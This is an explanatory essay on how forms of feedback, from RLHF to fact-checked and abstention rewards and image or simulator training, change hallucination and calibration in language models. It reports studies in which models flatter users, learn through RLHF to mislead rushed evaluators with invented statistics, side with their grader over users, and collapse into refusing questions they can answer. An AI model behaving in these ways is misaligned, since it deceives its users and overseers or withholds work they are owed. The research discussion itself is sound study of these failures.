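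Later studies of smaller models suggest that preference training is one cause of poor calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the third, which was also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO skips the reward model and directly makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The paper attributes the worse calibration to the DPO loss, which, unlike the loss in the earlier stages, doesn't push a model towards calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the methods it compared.

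The damage to calibration may be repairable, and it doesn't occur in every model. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured a calibration error of 21.2 per cent for GPT-4o and reduced it to 7.0 per cent with the help of a much smaller pretrained model. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the finished versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models were better calibrated than the pretrained ones at every size tested. The finished versions had been through several kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on preferences, but it does show that training after pretraining doesn't always make calibration worse.

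A model's calibration can get worse without the model making more false statements. Kalai and Vempala proved that a well-calibrated model has to invent rare facts, and GPT-4 became more truthful on TruthfulQA as its calibration declined. The harm is that the model's confidence is no longer a reliable way to pick out the answers that are probably wrong, either for a user or in a rule such as "abstain below 75 per cent".

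### What does a rater reward without checking?

Suppose a model can either guess a fact or say "I don't know", and its guess would be right with probability p. A rater looks up a share c of the answers. When they look, they prefer a right guess to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a wrong guess. When they don't look, they prefer the guess, because it sounds more useful. "I don't know" then wins with probability

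c × (1 − p)

A model's guess at a birthday it has never read is almost always wrong, so a rater who checks one answer in five will choose "I don't know" about 20 per cent of the time, and the reward model will learn to favour invented birthdays. To reverse this, the rater would have to check more than half the answers, or more than 71 per cent if the model's guesses are right 30 per cent of the time. Real raters are less consistent, and some like caution, but the calculation shows how raters who never prefer a falsehood they have recognised can still train a model to produce falsehoods.

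Raters also prefer answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed a large set of human comparisons and found that whether an answer matched the user's stated beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. When the reward model behind Claude 2 was given a persuasive answer endorsing a user's misconception and a correction with no explanation, it scored the endorsement higher 95 per cent of the time. The paper also tested five AI assistants. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

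A correction with no explanation was a weak alternative to endorsing the user's misconception. When the truthful answer also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, although for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher almost half the time. RLHF can't be the only source of sycophancy, because the models were already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

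### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people with little time judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, a model with seven billion weights answered a question about a passage and argued for its answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, which was too little time to read it all carefully. They earned twice as much for a correct decision. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests.

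| What the reward imitated | Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements by people with no time limit | Passage | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena | Passage | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| The few simple tests that people tend to run | Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

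Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but the evaluators became much worse at noticing when the models were wrong. They spent as much time on the answers as before, and slightly more on programs.

Hallucination was part of the reason. Models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, one model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up figures, and the evaluator commented that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Wrong programs also became harder to read after RLHF and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas those from before RLHF typically failed the first one.

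The models were small. The programming reward also came from an automatic test chosen to resemble human checking, so that part of the study isn't strictly about human preferences. But the mechanism is easy to see there, since the model learned to pass a test that covered too little.

*Machine Bullshit*, the 2025 study in which shopping assistants made more false claims after RLHF, also measured how closely those claims followed what the models seemed to believe. It defines a "bullshit index" as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the model's measured belief and its claim. The index is 1 if the two are unrelated. It is 0 if claims always follow beliefs or always contradict them, since a consistent liar has to keep track of the truth. The index went up after RLHF, so the assistants had become more indifferent to the truth rather than learned to lie. However, the training rewarded only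 the customer's immediate satisfaction, while commercial developers usually ask their raters to consider truthfulness as well.

A model can learn to do what its grader rewards even without training on human preferences. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that their grader favored one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. The run did not use preference training, so the weaknesses of human raters can't explain the result. It suggests that a model may learn to pursue whatever is rewarded, which makes it more important not to reward false statements.

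### Do corrections and consequences work better?

Human feedback can carry more information than a choice between two answers. In *RLHF-V* (Yu et al., 2023), people corrected a model's descriptions of photographs phrase by phrase. If a description mentioned a clock that wasn't in the picture, the annotator removed the clock. Training then gave extra weight to the corrected phrases. Like a sensory prediction error, this feedback shows what was wrong and what should have been there. With about 1,400 corrected examples, the model's hallucination rate fell by 34.8 per cent, and it did better than another model trained on 10,000 ordinary comparisons. The two systems differed in other ways, so the form of the feedback may not account for the whole difference. The annotators could also easily check every phrase against the photograph.

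Many developers now have AI models label preferences between answers about images, and these models don't always check the answers well. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) changed only the style of 96 answers about images, for example from "there is" to "there appears to be". Three leading models gave the reworded answers significantly higher scores and flagged fewer of them as hallucinated. In a large set of preferences labelled by models, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones. A model trained on these preferences with DPO hedged 2.3 times as often as before.

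This has the same fault as rewarding confidence, though it seems to be the opposite, because the judge responds to wording that has no connection with the picture. A hedge is useful only if it appears more often where the model is likely to be wrong. The researchers also labelled the same pool of answers by a different rule, which used internal features of the model that both words and images can activate. For each answer, they calculated the share of the features it activated that the image activated too. If an answer activated 20 and the image activated 15 of those, the answer scored 0.75. Training on preferences labelled this way reduced hallucination more than training on the AI judges' labels did, in three models and on three tests. The feedback was still one choice per pair, so the improvement came from the basis for that choice.

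Another approach is to delay the judgement. *RLHS* (2025), by several of the researchers behind *Machine Bullshit*, argues that ordinary RLHF goes wrong because raters judge an answer by the outcome they expect, which the answer itself can distort. For example, a customer who is wrongly told that a television has the feature they want will be pleased until they discover it is missing. In RLHS, evaluators see a simulation of what follows the purchase before they rate the answer. In simulated shops, restaurants and course advice, models trained this way served users better than models trained with ordinary RLHF, and they also did better on separate tests of truthfulness. Language models played the customers during training, though a study with people supported the result.

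This is close to what Silver and Sutton mean by grounded human feedback. It works for televisions because the consequence shows that the claim was false. But a reader of Craig Smith's biography could remain satisfied with it for years without finding out that the awards in it were invented.

### The case for human judgement

Wen and colleagues' study also contains evidence in favour of human feedback. When they rewarded the model for true correctness, its accuracy improved and its remaining errors misled people far less often. In the passage task, the "true" answers were the judgements of three to five people who had worked on each question with no time limit. People with the source and enough time can therefore supply a reward that favours the truth.

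Removing the raters' time limit is not enough, though. One of the reward models that made wrong answers more convincing was trained on judgements from people who also had no time limit. The reward model had to score new arguments without their help, and it was evidently easier to mislead than they were. Training with an answer key did not require a model to imitate human judgements.

Developers can also collect preferences about known errors. For GPT-4, OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT's users had flagged as untrue to collect more comparisons for its reward models. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, although it also started from a better pretrained model. Schulman's hope that reinforcement learning could teach models when to admit uncertainty also has some basis. The Decoder reported that models seem able to estimate whether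 they know the answer to a simple question, and a rater with the right expertise could reward them for acting on that estimate.

### Was Sutskever right?

According to Turing Post's summary, Sutskever expected better RLHF to reduce hallucination and eventually eliminate it. The evidence partly supports the claim that RLHF reduces hallucination. It made InstructGPT and GPT-4 less likely to repeat popular misconceptions, which fits Sutskever's view that a pretrained model often has the right answer and needs training to give it. But RLHF also brought back some of the made-up content that supervised fine-tuning had removed from InstructGPT. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, it made errors harder to spot.

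The second claim has not come true. In Hu and colleagues' test, leading models of early 2026 still picked the wrong scientist on 2.5 to 37 per cent of questions, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. The questions were designed to mislead, but the models had received far more training on feedback than any model available in 2023. A later forecast was also wrong. Raza Habib, who ran the AI company Humanloop, said in April 2024 that hallucination was "obviously solvable" and would take less than a year to solve, as Royle (2024) reported in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*. He reasoned that pretrained models are well calibrated and that training on preferences undoes this, so developers only had to preserve the original calibration. Exactly one year later, OpenAI released o4-mini, which got most SimpleQA questions wrong.

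Sutskever also described ChatGPT learning from its users by inferring from their reactions when an answer was not what they wanted. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flattering, showed the weakness of that idea, since users who don't know that an answer is false have no reason to react badly to it.

His forecast didn't specify what improving RLHF would involve. If it includes paying raters to look up every claim, nothing in these experiments suggests it would fail for facts they can find. But looking things up takes much longer than choosing the answer that reads better, and the reward model would still have to score millions of answers that no rater had checked.

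## Does feedback checked against facts reduce hallucination?

A human rater needs a long time to look up every claim, but a program can compare millions of answers with a list of correct ones. Developers can then penalize every wrong answer. Several groups tried this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with small open models and short factual questions, and wrong answers fell sharply in most of their experiments. They fell partly because the models declined to answer more often, which adds no knowledge, so we need the share of right answers as well as the share of wrong ones to judge a result.

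### A third reward for "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Another language model marked the responses against reference answers. The training method, GRPO, compares the score of each attempt at a question with the average score for that question.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, of which five are wrong and three are abstentions. Under a right-or-wrong reward, all eight earn the same, so the model learns nothing from them. If a right answer instead earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, the average reward is −0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Measured in standard deviations from the average, each abstention scores +1.29 and each wrong answer −0.77, so training makes abstaining more likely. If five attempts are right, two are abstentions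 and one is wrong, each abstention scores −0.71, and training makes abstaining less likely. The same rewards therefore train the model to abstain more on questions it can't answer and less on questions it usually can.

Later experiments changed the reward for abstaining. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried several fixed rewards on questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, made the reward depend on the model's other attempts at the same question. Abstaining earns −1, the same as an error, if any attempt is right, and +1 if none is.

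In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches Wikipedia, often several times, before it answers. The model received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for abstaining started from 1 − p^0.2, where p is the model's estimated chance of getting that question right, and the training procedure adjusted this reward if the model abstained too much or too little. The starting reward is 0.21 for a question the model gets right 30 per cent of the time, and 0.45 for one it gets right 5 per cent of the time.

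The table gives percentages before and after training. For the search agent, "before" means a copy trained with no reward for abstaining.

| Experiment | Model and questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, from memory | Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | 40.1 → 38.7 | 44.5 → 16.3 | 15.4 → 45.0 |
| Wei and colleagues, with retrieved documents | Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | 48.8 → 56.6 | 43.5 → 19.4 | 7.7 → 24.0 |
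| Jha and colleagues | Qwen-3-4B, MedMCQA | 65.4 → 48.0 | 27.3 → 10.3 | 7.3 → 41.0 |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, NaturalQuestions | 38.7 → 42.7 | 55.3 → 16.7 | 6.0 → 40.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, three sets of multi-step questions | 55.2 → 52.9 | 43.6 → 27.9 | 1.2 → 19.2 |

In every row, wrong answers fell by at least 15 percentage points, and abstentions replaced most of them. Right answers rose in only two rows. The medical model's right and wrong answers each fell by about 17 percentage points. That roughly fits its reward, because 0.3 points for abstaining makes answering worthwhile only above 65 per cent confidence, and about half of the answers it replaced with abstentions had been right. Its test had only about 100 questions, so the figures could easily be several percentage points out.

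Wei and colleagues also trained a copy of the same Llama model with RLHF. Across four sets of questions answered from memory, the model averaged 53.1 per cent wrong and 32.1 per cent right before training, and 57.8 per cent wrong and 20.7 per cent right after RLHF. The copy trained with three rewards got 20.5 per cent wrong and 31.0 per cent right. This is one research group's version of RLHF on a small model, but it directly compares the two kinds of feedback, and the copy whose answers were checked against facts gave far fewer wrong answers and more right ones.

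### Where do extra right answers come from?

Some of these models got more questions right, even though a reward can't teach a model a birthday it has never read. The largest gains came from plain right-or-wrong rewards. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, such a reward raised right answers from 38.7 to 56.3 per cent without search. Right answers also rose from 55.8 to 66.0 per cent on biomedical questions from a different source, so the model had learned more than the answers to its training questions. It probably had many of the facts already but gave them too rarely, as Sutskever would have expected. The model also stopped abstaining altogether, and it got the other 43.7 per cent of the original questions wrong.

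Gao and colleagues tried to keep some of this gain by training in two stages. In the first, half the questions used the right-or-wrong reward, so that the model practised answering. After this stage, it got 50.6 per cent right and 31.4 per cent wrong. The second stage used only their new rule. It cut wrong answers by 14.7 percentage points but also cut right answers by 7.9, so even the better methods lose some right answers.

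Mathematics is different because a model can work out an answer it has never seen. Jha and colleagues trained Granite, a small IBM model, on hard mathematics problems with a small penalty for abstaining. Its right answers rose from 46 to 66 per cent, and its wrong answers fell from 54 to 34 per cent. It never abstained, so nearly all of the drop in wrong answers came from getting more problems right.

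### The hallucination tax

Right-or-wrong rewards can also teach a model to answer questions that have no answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 solvable competition mathematics problems, then tested them on problems with missing information. One problem originally gave the average of the numbers left after one was erased from a run of whole numbers starting with 1. The test version left out the words "starting with 1", so it had no single solution. A model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

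After this training, the Llama model declined to answer at most 1 per cent of the questions in each of three sets of unanswerable questions, one of which was not about mathematics. The training did not encourage it to decline, because every training problem had a solution and abstaining never earned a reward.

Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarded the model for answering those with "I don't know". After this training, the Llama model declined 70 to 79 per cent of the unanswerable test questions. On the factual set, which included questions like "where are all aliens located?", a Qwen model went from declining 1 per cent to declining 94 per cent, although this training used only mathematics problems. Accuracy fell slightly on most tests, but by 7 to 10 points for three of the models on one competition. The smallest model hardly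 learned to abstain on mathematics.

This remedy isn't reliable for search agents. When Zhang and colleagues mixed 30 per cent unanswerable questions into the training data, an agent trained from scratch became too cautious, declining 52 per cent of the test questions and getting only 30.5 per cent right. An agent that had first imitated a stronger model's searches declined under 2 per cent after training on the same data.

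Shi and colleagues also cite evaluations in which models trained to reason at length hallucinated more than other models. In the best-known case, OpenAI's tests in April 2025, the reasoning model o3 gave false answers to 33 per cent of questions about public figures, compared with 16 per cent for the earlier o1. But o3 also got more questions right, and OpenAI's explanation was that it made more claims overall. This pattern resembles the effect of right-or-wrong rewards on the small models, though OpenAI had changed much else between o1 and o3 and did not identify what caused it.

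### When abstaining takes over

Training can also make a model abstain too often. With a reward of zero for abstaining, Jha and colleagues' Granite model declined 78 per cent of the medical questions, and with a reward of 0.3 it declined all of them. Zhang and colleagues gave an untrained search agent a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, and it declined 99.9 per cent of questions. To maximise its expected reward, the agent should have answered whenever it had more than a 5 per cent chance of being right.

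The quality of the check also matters. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, their model abstained on about 96 per cent of questions and answered none correctly.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model can get stuck like this. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question. The push that training gives to a model's willingness to answer is proportional to

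a × (1 − a)

This is 0.25 when a is one half, but only about 0.008 when a is 0.008. A model that has nearly stopped answering produces hardly any answers to reward. The KL penalty should pull the model back towards its starting point, but it shrinks by the same factor, so it is too weak to do this once answers become rare.

The model starts answering less and less if answering every question would lose points on average. Hard questions lower its general willingness to answer, so it answers fewer easy questions too. The average reward rises from below zero towards zero as this happens, so the model appears to be improving during training.

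Che and colleagues tested this by training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on a mixture of questions in which answering everything lost points. They tracked 500 questions the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time, so the training had made it decline questions it could still answer correctly. In a control run that removed only the rewards for the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

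The mixture was built to trigger the collapse, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is. In a single run with a larger model, the median recovered after more than 6,000 steps. But the condition fits the medical results. Before training, Granite would have lost 3.8 points per 100 questions under a +1, 0, −1 reward, while Qwen would have gained 38. With a reward of zero for abstaining, Granite declined 78 per cent of the questions and Qwen 16 per cent.

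One way to reduce the risk is to make the incentive depend on the question, as Gao and Zhang did. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the three fixed rewards and adjusts how strongly training reinforces each abstention. It adds 1 − 2p, where p is the share of the model's answers to that question that were right. If one answer in four is right, abstaining gets an extra 0.5, and if three in four are right, it loses 0.5. This did better than fixed rewards alone on only 17 of 31 test sets.

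### Scoring confidence, and scoring forecasts

Che and colleagues propose a larger change, which is to stop rewarding abstention during training. The model has to answer every question and report its confidence, c, as a number between 0 and 1. The score for the report is

1 − (y − c)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that reports 0.8 scores 0.96 when it is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, and over many questions it does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Once the model is in use, its makers can withhold any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold they choose.

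Rewarding honest confidence alone would favour wrong answers. A model with a 40 per cent chance of being right scores 0.76 on average if it reports a confidence of 0.4, but it could get a perfect score of 1 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0. Training therefore needs a separate reward for correct answers, large enough to outweigh that advantage. With both rewards, the small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent, and the share of questions on which its confidence was high enough to answer rose from 47 to about 80 per cent. A separate component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to state its confidence accurately in words.

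The same formula can score a forecast. If a model gives a 70 per cent chance that a bill will pass by June, it scores 0.91 if the bill passes and 0.51 if it doesn't. In 2025 Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion weights on the outcomes of questions from a prediction market. It matched OpenAI's o1 in accuracy and was better calibrated.

Forecasting is the clearest case of a language model learning from the world without having a body. No rater knows the outcome when the model answers, so the model can't improve its score by agreeing with raters. But the feedback is slow and affected by luck, since about three in ten of the events that a good forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance won't happen. Forecasting practice can teach a model how much confidence to assign its answers, but it can't teach missing facts such as who won a Pulitzer.

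### Search results, error messages and second thoughts

Search results can also give a model outside feedback while it is answering. In Wei and colleagues' results, before the new training, retrieved documents raised the Llama model's right answers on CRAG from 40.1 to 48.8 per cent, but its wrong answers barely fell, from 44.5 to 43.5 per cent. The documents mainly turned abstentions into right answers. A Qwen model gained more, with wrong answers falling from 48.1 to 38.4 per cent. After training with three rewards, documents raised the Llama model's right answers by 18 points and its wrong answers by only 3.

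Search supplies facts that a model lacks, and through training with the reward the model learns what to do when the search fails. Combining them works better than using either alone. Retrieved documents can be wrong or irrelevant, so a model also has to learn when not to rely on them.

Running code gives more specific feedback. If a model invents a function that doesn't exist, the program stops and the error message names the function. Like a sensory prediction error, the message shows where the mistake is, so the model can look up the real function and try again. But a program that runs without errors may still calculate the wrong thing, and no error message appears when a model invents a prize in a biography.

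Asking a model to check its work is much less dependable when it gets no outside feedback. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 got fewer school mathematics problems right after reviewing its own answers, and that earlier reports of successful self-correction had often relied on telling the model when it was wrong. Similarly, Claude 1.3 often apologised for correct answers when a user asked "Are you sure?", even though the question contained no new information about the subject.

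Comparing several independent answers from a model works better than asking it to review its answer. In Wei and colleagues' tests, letting the untrained Llama model answer many times and taking the most common response reduced hallucination and increased both right answers and abstentions. The late-2025 models that abstained when two of their answers disagreed also made fewer errors. Inconsistency is a sign of guessing, because a model that is guessing a birthday will often give a different date each time. The method can't catch a false claim that the model repeats consistently, such as a popular misconception about the Great Wall, so those errors have to be caught by checking a source or asking someone who knows the facts.

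### How often do the newest models hallucinate?

The firm Artificial Analysis runs an independent test called AA-Omniscience, which asks hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't lower it. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong about as often as they were right. GPT-6 Astra led the Artificial Analysis ranking with 44 after its release in 2026, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

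In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 at its highest setting. It got 79 per cent of the questions right, which implies it got about 12 per cent wrong and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9 per cent.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 per cent. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right, so the Gemini models were wrong on at most 4 per cent of all questions. They also had less knowledge, or at least answered fewer questions. Three settings of Fable 5.2 had the top three scores, the lowest of which was 64. The Gemini models scored lower, which at a 4 per cent hallucination rate means that more than a third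 of their answers were missing, partial or wrong. Someone who wants the most answers would choose Claude, but someone for whom a false answer would do serious harm might choose Gemini.

A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. On the older version of the test, a model with only about a billion weights had the lowest rate, 1 per cent. Knowledge and caution can also change separately between versions of one model. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the share of questions answered correctly rose from 65.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2 for Fable 5.1, but the share of the remaining questions answered wrongly rose from 63.6 to 72.6 per cent. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 22 to 24 per cent of all questions, and the net score stayed the same.

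These results don't show which kind of feedback was responsible. The firm attributed Fable 5's lead in June mainly to more correct answers, and Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that among open models, accuracy on this test rises strongly with size. That suggests the knowledge comes mainly from pretraining. The wide differences in caution more likely come from later training, but the companies don't publish enough about it to confirm this.

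Companies' own figures can look very different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2 per cent in its launch post, then changed it to 2 per cent a few hours later. OpenAI also changed the figure for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance.

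It would be a mistake to set Astra's 2 per cent beside a figure from AA-Omniscience. Fable 5.2's results alone give three different rates, depending on what we divide by:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12 out of 100 | 12% |
| Questions answered right or wrong | 12 out of 91 | 13% |
| Questions it failed to get right | 12 out of 21 | 57% |

Test results also depend on the choice of questions, access to search and safety filters. A test made of questions that are hard for models will produce more errors than a sample of ordinary conversations. Anthropic's filter passes some questions meant for Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so testers have to decide whether to count the older model's answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 per cent when the older model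 could answer in its place, and 56 per cent when the testers counted each refusal as a failure.

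## Does seeing or acting in a world reduce hallucination?

A model can learn from an answer key to stop inventing birthdays, without seeing or handling anything. People who expect sight and movement to reduce hallucination further may mean that training on images could reduce the false statements a model makes in text, that training on the results of actions could improve its reasoning about physical things, or that either could make it more truthful in general, including about matters it has never seen or handled. Only general truthfulness would help with Craig Smith's awards. Evidence for the narrower claims doesn't establish it, because a model could learn to count the cups on a table and still invent prizes.

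### Pictures, and the text that comes with them

Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested whether image training makes a language model's text more truthful in *Sight Beyond Text*. They attached the image half of CLIP, a network that matches photographs with captions, to six open language models with three or seven billion weights. They first trained only the connection between the image network and the language model, using 595,000 captioned pictures. Then they tuned the language models on 80,000 examples of instructions and answers about pictures. For the test, they removed the image parts and gave the language models TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, as plain text.

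They tuned some models by adjusting every weight and others with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. The scores below come from a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and measure the share of probability a model assigns to the true answers.

| Model with seven billion weights | Before image tuning | All weights tuned | Light tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, pretrained only | 38.9% | 40.2% | 46.0% |
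| LLaMA 2 Chat, also trained with RLHF | 44.6% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| LLaMA, pretrained only | 34.1% | 35.8% | – |
| Vicuna, which is LLaMA tuned on users' conversations | 47.0% | 35.8% | – |

With light tuning, LLaMA 2 overtook the version that Meta had trained on more than a million human annotations. But Vicuna lost 11 points, which left it level with LLaMA. Image tuning apparently removed whatever Vicuna had gained from the conversations.

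Most of LLaMA 2's improvement remained when Tu and colleagues tuned models on the same instructions and answers without the pictures. The pictures added 2.5 points on average across tests of truthfulness and ethics. Tu and colleagues credit the quality of the text, and argue that it is still connected to the world because it describes real images. But the connection was indirect, because GPT-4 had written the answers from captions and the positions of objects, without seeing the pictures. An ordinary photograph is also unlikely to show whether coughing can stop a heart attack. LLaMA 2 most likely learned a better way of answering, as it might have from any good set of example answers.

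Tuning every weight also made some models lose knowledge. LLaMA's score on a broad set of four-option exam questions fell from 36.8 to 27.7 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Light tuning caused almost no such loss.

Later work suggests that the loss of knowledge remains a problem. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) tested models on trivia about Basque culture after training them on 173,000 examples, 17 per cent of them text without images. The text examples helped, but the models still did considerably worse than the language models they had started from. This matters for hallucination because a model may guess when asked about a fact it has forgotten. Qin and colleagues had found that image training hardly changed what models knew about categories, though it helped them use that knowledge.

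Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Multimodal View Training*, which kept the facts the same and changed only their form. They turned each training text into speech and an image of the written words, then trained a model to give the same answer to all three. Its recall of the facts was 15.2 percentage points higher than with text alone, even though the images added no information about the world beyond what was in the text. Kulshreshtha and colleagues argue that varied forms push the changes in the weights towards the content the forms share. If so, anyone who finds that photographs improve a model's factual accuracy has to rule out variety alone as the cause.

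### A vase without flowers

Models that receive images also hallucinate about them. In object hallucination, a model mentions something that isn't in the picture, such as flowers in an empty vase. The image contains all the evidence the model needs, so the error comes from how the model uses it.

Sign language translation is a good place to study this, because the video contains the whole message. Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding or Guessing?*, measured how much each translated word depended on the video. One of their measures is

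margin = ln p(word | correct video) − ln p(word | no video or wrong video)

For the second term they use the higher of the two probabilities. Suppose a model writes "rain" with a probability of 0.8. If it would have given "rain" 0.7 without the video, the margin is only 0.13, and the model was mostly guessing from the preceding words. If it would have given "rain" 0.1, the margin is 2.1, and the prediction depended mostly on the video. These margins, combined with a measure of how far the model's internal states shifted when the video was removed, predicted which translations contained hallucinations better than the model's confidence did. Models that translated straight from video, without written labels for the signs as an intermediate step, used the video less and hallucinated more.

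Training can correct much of this without improving the model's vision. *MoHoBench* (2025) tests models with questions that can't be answered from the accompanying picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that takes images, scored 28.9 out of 100 for honesty, and InternVL2.5-8B scored 13.1. After training on honest answers, or on preferences for honest answers over dishonest ones, both scored above 95, though the Qwen model became somewhat less helpful. RLHF-V's phrase-by-phrase corrections likewise reduced errors about photographs by changing only the feedback.

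Models answer misleading questions about images much less accurately than plain ones. In *When Slower Isn't Truer*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a test called TruthfulVQA from 5,000 images, most of them chosen because they mislead. Each image comes with three multiple-choice questions, each more misleading than the last. The first might ask how many people are in the picture. The second contains a false suggestion, for example by asking how far the sun is from a person's foot. The third starts with a false argument, such as that horses are now as intelligent as five-year-old children, and asks whether a horse can therefore play the accordion. Across more than 50 models, average accuracy was 81.9 per cent on the first kind of question, 55.4 per cent on the second and 45.0 per cent on the third. The misleading questions may also be harder in other ways, so the deception may not account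 for the whole drop.

Models trained to reason at length did worse than chat models from the same families. The reasoning model QVQ-72B had a calibration error of 0.325, compared with 0.188 for the chat model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Those two differ in their training, but Fang and colleagues also asked five chat models to reason step by step, without changing their weights. All five became less accurate, by 2.8 to 8.3 percentage points. They think that a model reasoning this way commits early to one reading of the picture and then elaborates on it.

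*Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) supports that explanation with newer models, including Google's open Gemma 4. It inserted false statements into the written reasoning of ten models and measured how often they recovered. The models tended to rely on these statements, which seemed to be their own, over the picture. Ortega and colleagues described the same mistake with the prize and the frog, where a model treats its own output as evidence.

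According to *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026), training a model to reason on text alone improved its scores on reasoning tests that involved images and sound, but made its perception worse. A smaller amount of audio-visual training afterwards preserved its perception and most of the reasoning gain.

### Lessons from a simulated house

Images alone leave out what happens after an action, which is what LeCun and Sutton care most about. In *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried to supply that missing experience with VirtualHome, a household simulator. They collected experience in two ways. In one, a search program looked for a series of steps that would achieve a goal, such as setting a table. It earned 2 points for each part of the goal it achieved and lost 0.1 for each step. In the other, simulated people wandered at random,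 moving things, while the simulator recorded where everything went. The researchers turned the records into text and fine-tuned several language models on them.

GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, improved from 30.4 to 67.0 per cent on counting questions. In a typical question, someone put an apple on a table, turned on a television and put a cup on the table, and the model had to say how many objects were on the table. On questions where it had to list the rooms an object had passed through, GPT-J improved from 33.9 to 98.7 per cent, compared with ChatGPT's score of 59.5 per cent.

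To protect what the models already knew, Xiang and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

loss = loss on the new tasks + λ × sum of Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before the new training, and Fᵢ estimates how much the model's earlier performance depended on it. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.5λ if its F is 50, but only 0.01λ if its F is 1. The new training therefore mostly changes weights that mattered less to the earlier performance. This worked fairly well, with GPT-J's average loss on ordinary text rising only from about 1.24 to 1.26.

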